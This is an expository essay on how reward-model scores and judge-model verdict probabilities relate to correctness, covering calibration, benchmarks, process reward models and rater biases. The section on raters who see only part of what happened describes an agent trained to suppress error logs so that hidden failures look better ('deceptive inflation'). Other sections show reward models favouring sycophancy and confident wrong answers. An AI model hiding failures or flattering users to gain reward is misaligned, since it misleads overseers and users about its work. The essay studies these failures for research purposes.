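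The assumption of independence can also fail. Two responses that give the same answer are right or wrong together, and if two responses give rival answers, at most one can be right. Hard questions produce many wrong answers, but this doesn't break independence if the reward model can detect from the prompt that the question is hard, because p₁ and p₂ then already reflect the difficulty.

### Rival answers

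In the running example A and B exclude each other. If p_A and p_B are their probabilities and the program keeps only questions where one of the two is right, the paragraph for A wins with probability

p_A / (p_A + p_B) = σ(ln p_A − ln p_B)

and therefore

r = ln(probability of being right) + constant

A score gap of 1.79 means A is six times as probable as B. Their probabilities could be 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.06 and 0.01, with the remaining probability going to answers that nobody proposed.

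The running example allows only two answers, so their probabilities sum to 1 and σ(r_A − r_B) is the credence in A. A gap of 1.79 gives 6/7, or 0.86. The formula for independent responses gives the same figure once we condition on exactly one of them being right.

Unreliable raters are different. If a rater's credences in A and B sum to 1, the difference between them is 2c_A − 1, so

c_A = 1/2 + (r_A − r_B) / 2β

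The gap between two scores doesn't depend on the constant, but it still depends on β. A gap of 1.79 means a credence of 0.72 if β is 4 and 0.59 if β is 10. Applying the logistic function directly to the gap gives 0.86, which in either case would greatly overstate how convinced the raters were.

### A credence over several candidates

With more than two candidates, the counterpart of the logistic function is the softmax, which gives candidate i the share

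e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + … + e^(r_n))

Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the prompt constant cancels. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities as scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4, namely 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

If the set is known to contain exactly one right answer, these shares are credences under both answer-key accounts. For independent responses, the probability that only candidate i is right equals its odds multiplied by the probability that all the candidates are wrong. The second factor is the same for every candidate, so the probabilities are proportional to the odds, as is e^r. For rival answers, learning that one of the candidates is right means dividing each probability by their sum, as the softmax does.

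For unreliable raters, the softmax gives how often each candidate would come first in their rankings, rather than their credence that it is correct. Suppose their credences in four answers are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With β = 10, the softmax gives the leading answer 0.85, because the raters agree on which answer is most likely to be correct even though they are unsure that it is.

Even under the favourable accounts, the softmax discards the probability that no candidate is right. For the independent responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 of being right, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. With probabilities 0.10 and 0.018, it is 88%. The softmax gives the better response 0.86 in both cases. Even if four answers are all absurd, their softmax probabilities sum to 1. The researcher has to know that the right answer is in the set, because this can't be inferred from the scores.

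The candidates also have to be different answers. If two paragraphs argue for A and one argues for B, and all three have the same score, the softmax gives A a total probability of 2/3. Adding a third paragraph for A with the same score would raise this to 3/4, even if it contained no new evidence. A sender that could submit several paragraphs could therefore raise an answer's probability by repeating the same argument.

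### How well calibrated the softmax is

These derivations show what a perfectly trained reward model's scores would mean. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) checked actual reward models on RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' benchmark of how well reward models pick out good responses.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. "Right" has a different sense in each:

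| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently call it accurate |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program confirms that it meets a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | It passes a majority vote and a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It correctly declines the request, judged against rubrics |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt rather than a slightly altered one |

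The remaining domain, Ties, contains 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues used it to test whether reward models score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers to others. Thies and colleagues left Ties out because it breaks the condition that exactly one candidate is right.

The benchmark was hard for the reward models of 2025. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, among the best when it appeared, chose the right response on 96% of the Safety prompts but only 42% of the Precise Instruction Following prompts.

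For every Bradley–Terry reward model on the benchmark's leaderboard, Thies and colleagues converted the four scores for each prompt into each response's probability of being the best. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings and gives the probabilities of first place as the softmax of the scores. They then pooled the probabilities across all responses and prompts and computed the ECE over ten equal-width bins. They excluded two reward models trained by quantile regression, whose outputs don't have a Bradley–Terry interpretation.

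It is unclear whether the method exponentiates the scores before normalizing them. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each score by the sum of the four scores, which is correct for strengths that are already positive. Applied to raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it would give "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the results would change with the prompt constant. The paper explains elsewhere that networks often output logarithms of strengths, which have to be exponentiated, so the printed formula is probably shorthand.

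Among the ten best-calibrated reward models that Thies and colleagues report, good calibration tended to go with high accuracy. Across the leaderboard, a reward model's calibration rank matched its overall rank more closely than it matched its rank in any single domain, though still imperfectly. Among the domains, it matched most closely in Focus and Safety and least closely in Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that in Focus and Safety a response can be more or less correct, so a reward model's confidence can follow the response's quality. In Math, one small error makes a response wrong, and confidence is a poorer guide.

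This explanation is plausible, but part of the link between calibration and accuracy follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a reward model always gives one response a probability of 1 and the other three 0, and it picks the right response for 76% of prompts. The responses at 1 are right 76% of the time, a gap of 0.24, and the responses at 0 are right 8% of the time, a gap of 0.08. Since a quarter of the probabilities are 1s and three quarters are 0s, the ECE is 0.12. For any reward model this confident, the ECE is half the error rate, so ranking by calibration is the same as ranking by accuracy. Real reward models are less extreme, but the closer they come to this, the less the correlation shows about whether their confidence is informative.

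The number of prompts also matters. Focus and Safety supply 54% of the prompts in the pooled ECE, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply only 19%, so a reward model's performance on Focus and Safety has more influence on its calibration. Prompt counts can't fully explain the correlations, though, because Factuality has more prompts than Safety and its correlation was not among the strongest.

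Factuality and Math are the relevant domains for reading scores as beliefs about the world, and they contain 37% of the prompts. So a reward model could be well calibrated overall because it is good at recognising refusals and off-topic answers. Math, where correctness is clearest, is also one of the two domains where accuracy was least related to calibration.

### Fixing the constant

Wang and colleagues remove the prompt constant by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response "good" if raters would prefer it to the reference, and the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). For harmlessness, their references were variations of "I can't answer that". No stock reply was suitable for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the language model before reinforcement learning and used the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference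 score.

The result is a probability of a definite claim, but the claim is only that the response beats the reference. On a hard question where nearly all the sampled responses are wrong, a wrong answer can beat the 85th percentile comfortably. To reach correctness, the researcher needs a reference whose own probability of being right is known. Even then, the answer depends on how the labels arose. Suppose the reference is right with probability 0.1 and another response scores 1.79 higher:

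| How the labels arose | What the score means | Probability that the response is right |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow their beliefs unreliably, β = 10 | β × credence + constant | 0.28 |
| Answer key, independent responses | Log-odds + constant | 0.40 |
| Answer key, rival answers | Log of probability + constant | 0.60 |

When responses are independent, an obviously correct reference doesn't help, because a response that is certain to be right has infinite log-odds. A useful reference has some chance of being wrong, and that chance is harder to determine exactly.

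A method that takes less work is to centre the scores by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt. This also cancels the constant, but the centred scores then depend on the quality of the sampled responses. A pair of responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 has centred scores of 0.90 and −0.90, and so does a pair with probabilities 0.10 and 0.018. A centred score of zero means "average for this question", so on an easy question a response that scores zero could be almost certainly right.

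Labels on an absolute scale can supply the fixed reference point that comparisons lack. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scores give developers no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. Its reward model spreads probability over a fixed set of ratings for each response, and the chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. Annotators also mark some responses as good, normal or bad, and training moves the probability for those responses into the matching part of the scale. Adding these labels changed accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by no more than about one percentage point on average. This is unsurprising, because most such benchmarks test whether a reward model orders responses correctly, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order. The labels do make a high rating meaningful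 without a comparison, though "good" covers a text's general quality and not only whether it is true.

### Verifiers trained on correctness

The most direct solution is to train on the claim of interest. A verifier is a model that learns from individual responses, each with a label saying whether it is right. Wang and colleagues use this case as a warm-up for their own method. If training minimises the log score of these labels, the ideal output is

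r = log-odds that the response is right

with no constant, so σ(r) is a probability of correctness for a single response. It can be low for every candidate at once, which the softmax could never show.

The share of right responses in the training data still affects the verifier's probabilities. Suppose 20% of a language model's responses are right, and the developers drop some of the wrong ones so that the verifier is trained on equal numbers of each. This multiplies the odds of being right by 4, so a response that the trained verifier scores at 0.5 actually has a 0.2 probability of being right. The developers can reverse this shift because they know its size. If the verifier is later used on harder questions, the share of right responses may shift again by an amount they don't know.

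A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step in a chain of reasoning. Developers often read a score between 0 and 1 as the probability that continuing from that step will lead to a correct final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know*. They used a language model to generate many partial solutions to mathematics problems, continued each one several times, and counted how many continuations ended correctly. The process reward models they tested often overestimated the language models' success rates, most of all for weaker language models and for problems from the AIME, a difficult competition outside the reward models' training data.

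Park and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the chance of success depends on which language model continues the solution, and the process reward model's input doesn't identify that model. A half-finished proof might have a 0.9 chance of success if one model continues it and a 0.2 chance if another does. The score is therefore partly a belief about the sender's abilities, like the judge's forecast that the next response will be correct. This complication doesn't arise for a finished solution, which no model has to continue.

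These errors can lead a developer to make too few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success requires ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 5 attempts when p = 0.5 and 29 when p = 0.1. A developer who trusts a score of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1 will stop after 5 attempts and have only a 41% chance of a correct answer. Park and colleagues retrained the output layer to predict cautious estimates as well as typical ones, so that a developer could plan for the lower figure.

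*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports the same overconfidence and proposes another correction, which substantially improved calibration for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. Training on correctness thus makes a score an estimate of the probability of correctness, but that estimate can still be badly wrong on new problems.

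### When the order is enough

Many uses of reward models don't require probabilities. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. When a developer generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the choice unchanged. Park and colleagues agree that this selection works without calibrated scores, though they want calibrated scores for other purposes.

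Sun and colleagues also question whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry formula. Their alternative treats each response separately and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether it was chosen or rejected. The classifier estimates the chance that a response would win a comparison with another response chosen at random. Like a verifier, it gives a single response a probability, but its training labels record only which response won, so a wrong answer that is usually compared with worse ones can get a high probability.

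The argument from ranking is convincing for picking the best of several responses, but less so for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues explain that the ideal result then multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/γ), where r is the response's score and γ is the strength of the penalty. The prompt constant doesn't affect this result, because it scales every response by the same factor. Stretching the scores changes the result even when it leaves their order unchanged.

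In an example from Wang and colleagues with γ = 1, two responses beat a good reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the raw scores differ by 2.3, so training raises the better response's probability relative to the other's by a factor of about 10. If developers replace each score with ln σ(r − r_ref), the order stays the same but the factor falls to 1.01. So if a misleading paragraph has a small advantage over an honest one, training could make it ten times as common relative to the honest one under one reward model and hardly more common under another, even if both models rank every response identically.

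## What a preference score leaves out about correctness

A misleading paragraph gains an advantage in training only if it outscores an honest one, and for most reward models that depends on what human raters chose. Which answer is true affects the score indirectly. A rater forms a belief about the answer and chooses between two responses, and the reward model learns to assign scores from many such choices. Each step can lose information about the truth. For example, two raters who choose a paragraph arguing for answer A produce the same label, even if one believed it and the other only liked its style.

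### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training learns when raters cannot see everything. Their raters see an observation, such as a log file, and form credences about the events behind it. These credences make up a matrix B, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible course of events. Each row sums to 1. A list G gives the true value of each course of events. To a rater who sees observation o, the expected value is

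(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over every course of events s. She then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with expected values in place of scores:

P(rater chooses o over o′) = σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

If each course of events always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons recovers B·G, apart from an added constant. Its score measures how good the behaviour looks to the raters, and the true values G affect that score only through what the raters believe.

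In Lang and colleagues' main example, a software agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The rater reads only the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. The drivers are worth 1 and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failure that appears in the log costs 5, and a hidden failure costs a little more, say 6, because the rater dislikes concealment. When the log reports the drivers and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the rater gives each possibility a credence of 0.5:

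| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |

Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a course of events as the amount by which the rater's estimate of its value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The hidden failure has an overestimation error of 3. Stopping early has an underestimation error of 3, because the rater suspects an honest agent of hiding something.

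With β = 1, a rater comparing the two failed installations chooses the hidden failure 88% of the time. If she could see everything, she would choose it 27% of the time. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns 3.5 on average. One that hides them earns 3 but appears to earn 4.5, so training favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With these values, it happens whenever the rater's credence in a hidden failure is below 5/6. In their simulations with artificial raters, the learned behaviour switched from hiding to logging exactly where the theory predicted.

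More suspicious raters do not solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater assigns a probability of 0.9 to a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging the likely error is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favors the attempt, because its log shows the rater that no failure was hidden.

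Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy would vanish on average if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, which they consider unrealistic. In signalling terms, such a rater is a receiver that has fully adapted to its sender. If the agent always hid its failures and never stopped early, the rater would know that a log with one success meant a hidden failure, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding it. Raters usually label responses before training has changed the model's behavior, so they have no chance to adapt to the sender that their labels produce.

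In the running example, the rater reads the whole paragraph, and the only thing she doesn't know is the state, whether A or B is true. Suppose a true answer is worth 5 to her and a false one nothing. If her credence in A is c, she values the paragraph for A at 5c. Now suppose B is true and the paragraph raises her credence in A from 0.5 to 0.7. She then values the paragraph at 3.5 instead of 2.5, although its true value is 0. The paragraph therefore earns a higher reward by misleading her.

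### Belief and value in one choice

The 5 in this example is a value, and it may differ between raters. Suppose the question is whether a daily glass of red wine protects the heart, with A for yes and B for no. Maya thinks A is probably true and cares only about the truth. Tom thinks A is probably false, but he enjoys wine and likes to read that it is good for him.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
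| Credence in A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of a true answer | 5 | 5 |
| Extra value of hearing A | 0 | 4 |
| Expected value of the paragraph for A | 4 | 6 |
| Expected value of the paragraph for B | 1 | 3 |
| Gap | 3 | 3 |

With β = 1, both choose the paragraph for A 95% of the time. If they value good writing equally, they also agree on every combination of polished and clumsy paragraphs for A and B. A reward model trained only on Maya's choices would predict the same preferences as one trained only on Tom's, even though Maya believes A and Tom doesn't.

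In general, if a true answer is worth v, the extra value of hearing A is t, and the credence in A is c, the gap is

v(2c − 1) + t

Any credence is compatible with any gap, given a suitable t. More labels on the same question cannot determine which combination of credence and t is correct, just as they could not determine β, and each new question adds another unknown credence. Lang and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), who show more generally that, without further assumptions, one cannot learn both a person's values and how she turns them into choices.

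More information can separate the two. If a researcher tells both raters that A is false and asks them to choose again, Maya's gap becomes −5 and Tom's −1. Maya now picks the paragraph for A less than 1% of the time, while Tom still picks it 27% of the time.

Even complete knowledge of the raters' beliefs may not be enough to recover the true values from their choices. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the matrix B is known, the choices determine the true values up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity, the set of changes to the values that average out to zero in every row of B. For instance, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched on error suppression. If the rater gives each case a credence of 0.5, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of her choices. A reward model could therefore fit the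 data perfectly and still give the agent a high reward for suppressing errors. Ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in four simulated cases, and taking the raters' beliefs into account corrected three of them. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent still hid its errors.

### Shared doubt and divided taste

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values, but a preference dataset pools the choices of many people. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose the paragraph for A. The Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and at least three situations could produce it.

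Raters might choose the paragraph for A over the paragraph for B 60% of the time because they are all unsure which answer is true. If a true answer is worth 5 and β = 1, a rater whose credence in A is 0.54 chooses the paragraph for A at that rate. The same 60% could come from 100 raters of whom 60 are certain of A and 40 are certain of B. It could also come from 100 raters who think A and B equally likely and choose by length, if 60 prefer short answers, 40 prefer long ones, and the paragraph for A is shorter.

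If the researcher tells everyone which answer is true, the unsure raters and the divided believers will mostly choose it. Raters who care only about length will still split 60 to 40. To distinguish the unsure raters from the divided believers, the researcher could show each rater the same pair again, because only the unsure raters would often change their choice.

Ordinary preference data allow neither check because, as Sun and colleagues observed, a typical response appears in only one comparison. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in each situation, which converts back to 0.6. This is close to the raters' credence in A only in the first situation, where it is slightly too high.

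### How a fluent wrong answer wins

A simple way to represent these influences is to write the score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × credence that the answer is right + w₂ × length + w₃ × fluency + w₄ × assurance + constant

A preference score reflects the raters' credence, as far as the reward model can predict it from the text. Suppose one paragraph argues for A and another for B, and B is true. The paragraph for A is smooth and confident, while the one for B is short and begins with "I'm not certain, but". Most raters still lean slightly towards B.

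| Feature | Weight | Paragraph for A (wrong) | Paragraph for B (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' credence | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Length in words | 0.01 | 70 | 30 |
| Fluency, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Assurance, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Score | | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The wrong answer, A, scores higher by 0.9, which the logistic function converts to a preference probability of 0.71. Someone who read this as a credence would conclude that A is probably true, although the raters' credence in A is only 0.4. Correctness has by far the largest weight in the formula, but A still scores higher because the two answers differ by only 0.2 in credence and by much more in presentation.

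If the raters could look up the answer, their credences would be 0 and 1. With the same weights, the right answer would then score 1.5 higher, and the raters would choose it 82% of the time. Presentation therefore matters most on questions raters cannot settle, which are also where a sender has the best chance of misleading them.

The effects of real features are harder to separate. A confident tone can make raters both like a response more and believe it, in which case part of its effect appears under credence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that, in one reward model, extra length did little to raise the score beyond about 100 tokens. It also cites research in which a language model that learned to exploit a reward model's bias towards length came to agree with users more, and vice versa. An estimate of the weight on length may therefore include some of the effect of agreement.

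### Confidence, agreement and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), an early study of raters, used outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also influenced which errors they marked, so it affected their beliefs about the outputs as well as their preferences. Overall preference scores captured many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

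Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of responses, one good ("chosen") and one worse ("rejected"), from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10 and appended a random number to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In two of the comparisons, the responses were identical except for this number. The table gives the results as percentages of the pairs for two ordinary reward models and for Tulu-2-DPO, a language model that was trained directly on preferences and whose probabilities imply a reward.

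| Which response scored higher | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen over rejected, no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Chosen with high confidence over the same text with low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected with high confidence over the same text with low | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Rejected with high confidence over chosen with low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

The result for chosen responses is not a fault in itself, since a good answer deserves confidence. The result for rejected responses is damaging, because a high confidence number should have counted against the answer. Appending the numbers raised the share of pairs in which ArmoRM preferred the rejected response from 8% to 59%. Leng and colleagues drew the numbers at random within each range, so they carried no information about quality. The reward models therefore can't be defended here on the grounds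 that stated confidence is evidence of correctness when the sender's confidence tracks the truth.

Leng and colleagues reduced the Llama reward model's bias toward high confidence by training it further on pairs that rewarded high confidence only in chosen responses. Before this training, the model scored the confident version of a rejected response higher in 94% of cases. Afterward it did so in 38%, and it still ranked ordinary pairs about as accurately as before, so accurate ranking did not depend on the bias.

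These reward models are now old, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in five newer ones, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The tests used multiple-choice and short-answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, with each answer given either plainly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five significantly favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

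Fein and colleagues then edited each model's internal activations to remove the direction that distinguishes hedged from plain answers. Afterwards, every model scored plain answers higher on questions where it had originally ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where it had not. So the reward models contained some information about when they were likely to be wrong, but a general penalty on hedging had hidden it in the scores.

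Newer reward models were often biased against long responses. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with right ones, which were either of similar length (about 170 words) or padded to nearly 480. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually favoured the right solution when it was padded. Several newer models gave padded solutions lower scores, sometimes lower than a short wrong one. Their developers had chosen training data to eliminate a preference for long responses, and apparently overcorrected. Subtracting a further penalty for length would make these models worse.

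Preference scores can also favour agreement with the user over correctness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) compared responses that correct a user's mistaken belief with responses that convincingly endorse it. Human raters and preference models (another name for reward models) both favoured the endorsement a non-negligible fraction of the time. Optimising responses against the preference model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy, though the overall effect was mixed. When that model picked the best of several responses, its choices were consistently more sycophantic than those of a version designed to avoid sycophancy.

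### Testing preference and correctness separately

The biases show that features other than correctness affect the score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that tests separately how well the score tracks human preference and how well it tracks correctness. The preference half contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two anonymous models. The correctness half uses questions from five established benchmarks with automatic checks. For each question, one language model wrote 32 responses, and the test pairs a right response with a wrong one from that set. Using the same model for both removes many differences in style.

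Frick and colleagues tested reward models and judges, giving each judge two alternative prompts from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval evaluations. The figures below are percentages of pairs in which the model agreed with the voter or picked the correct response.

| Model | Human votes | Correctness, average | Mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 67 | 69 | 79 | 59 | 68 |
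| Athene-RM-8B (reward model) | 65 | 62 | 71 | 55 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67 | 68 | 86 | 63 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65 | 59 | 63 | 56 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard prompt | 64 | 63 | 73 | 56 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AlpacaEval prompt | 65 | 59 | 66 | 56 | 52 |

The two halves are not directly comparable, because voters disagree with one another and even a perfect predictor would fall well short of 100% on the votes. The differences between rows are more informative. Switching Claude from the AlpacaEval prompt to the Arena-Hard prompt raised its agreement with voters by 2 points and its accuracy on correctness by 9. The same switch raised Llama's accuracy by 4 points but slightly lowered its agreement with voters. A developer who chose Llama's prompt for its agreement with voters would have picked the one that was worse at recognising right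 answers.

Frick and colleagues then trained nine copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 human votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on the preference half predicted these votes better than accuracy on the correctness half did, because, as they remark, "correctness and human preference do not necessarily align." Using human votes as the outcome favours the preference half. Still, the reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the right program over the wrong one only 44% of the time, worse than chance, yet the language model trained with it came third of the nine, and voters clearly preferred it to the original.

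A high reward-model score can overstate even how much people like a response, because some errors enter only when the model learns from the raters' choices. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores that five reward models gave to various language models with those models' Chatbot Arena ratings. The two were strongly correlated, but the reward models overrated certain language models, most notably a preference-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9b, which they sometimes scored above models that voters considered much stronger. For this model against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch between the win rate implied by the scores and the one implied by the votes ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the largest possible error.

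### When raters do track the truth

Raters care about truth to some extent, and on many questions they can recognise it. A reward model trained on their choices picked the right solution to a mathematics problem 79% of the time when the same language model wrote both solutions, which would be unlikely if raters chose on style alone. Some of that accuracy may come from labels that developers added from answer keys. In graduate-level science, where few raters could check an answer, the same reward model was right only 59% of the time. This is roughly what the weighted sum predicts.

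In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) defend raters more directly against the charge that raters teach models to flatter. Agreeing with the user is a failure only if the user is wrong, so the researchers also recorded whether each user's claim was valid. They sampled three datasets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, for which paid workers imagined themselves as the user; Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In a check on 299 examples, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human graders 92% of the time.

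For each dataset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they chose the less agreeable one:

| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
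| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement only weakly overall, and ties were the most common outcome in every dataset. On factual matters, raters in all three datasets favoured agreement more when the claim was valid than when it was contested, as they should if they were responding partly to the truth. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured responses that endorsed the claim, while the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the voters were choosing the response they personally liked, and that the annotators may have had values more explicitly in mind. The same score gap could therefore reflect sound judgement in one dataset and a liking for approval in another.

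They also point out that a reward model can learn a bad rule from accurate labels. Suppose users are right 80% of the time and raters always choose the correct response. A reward model could learn simply to favour agreement with the user, and it would match the raters on 80% of the pairs. On the other 20%, where the user is mistaken, it would score the wrong answer higher every time.

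## Probabilities read from a judge model's verdict tokens

A researcher can ask a judge whether a claim is true, but cannot ask a reward model. If the judge has to answer "Yes" or "No", the probability it gives to "Yes" looks like a credence in the claim. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, credit the idea to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose P(True) method is to show a language model an answer it has just written and ask whether the answer is true. The reading is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". A judge usually reads another model's text instead of its own, but the calculation is the same.

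### From a prompt to a number

The first step is to write the prompt. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, uses a typical one. It gives the judge a question, a reference answer and a predicted answer, asks whether the prediction is correct, and tells it to answer "ONLY yes or no". That judge only has to compare the two answers. The running example has no reference answer, so the prompt would contain the question and the paragraph and ask whether A, spelled out in full, is the true answer.

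The researcher reads the judge's next-token probabilities at the verdict position, the place where "Yes" or "No" will appear. She then adds up the probability, or mass, on all the tokens that mean yes, does the same for no, and calculates

p(yes) = mass on yes / (mass on yes + mass on no)

Suppose the probabilities at the verdict position are these:

| Next token | Probability | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
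| "Yes" | 0.40 | Yes |
| "yes" | 0.08 | Yes |
| "Yes" with a space before it | 0.02 | Yes |
| "No" | 0.10 | No |
| "no" | 0.12 | No |
| "NO" | 0.03 | No |
| "The" | 0.15 | Neither |
| "Not" | 0.05 | Neither |
| All other tokens | 0.05 | Neither |

The mass on yes is 0.50 and on no 0.25, so p(yes) is 0.67. Looking up only "Yes" and "No" would give 0.80, because "Yes" holds most of the mass on yes, while "No" holds less than half of the mass on no. Counting every token that begins with "no" would include "Not" and give 0.63. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, found 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 that match such a rule, including "November". In their experiments, matching whole words instead of beginnings changed the judge's AUROC by no more than about 0.001. This suggests that the choice of rule has little effect on ranking, but the probabilities could change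 without affecting the ranking.

Normalising also hides the 0.25 on tokens that are neither verdict. "The" might open "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", so the judge could be agreeing anywhere from 50% to 75% of the time, depending on what the replies in that quarter meant. Another judge might put 0.02 on yes, 0.01 on no and 0.97 elsewhere. Its p(yes) is also 0.67, but its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, therefore log the total mass on the verdicts with each reading. The precaution is worth taking even with recent models. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, when rating emotions in videos from 1 to 5 with its thinking kept to a minimum, often put a substantial share of its probability on tokens that were not ratings.

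### Ratings and pairs of responses

Many judges rate a response on a scale. Evaluators usually keep the rating that the judge writes, which is normally the most probable one. An alternative is the expected rating,

Σ k × P(token for rating k)

where the sum runs over all the ratings. Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 9 gives one response a 7 with probability 0.55 and an 8 with probability 0.45. It gives another response a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The most probable rating is 7 for both, a tie, while the expected ratings are 7.45 and 6.9. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods using four judges and found that the expected value was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

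The expected rating is better for ranking, but it isn't a credence. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 9 both have an expected rating of 5. The meaning of a 7 also depends on the prompt, which may cover helpfulness or style as well as truth.

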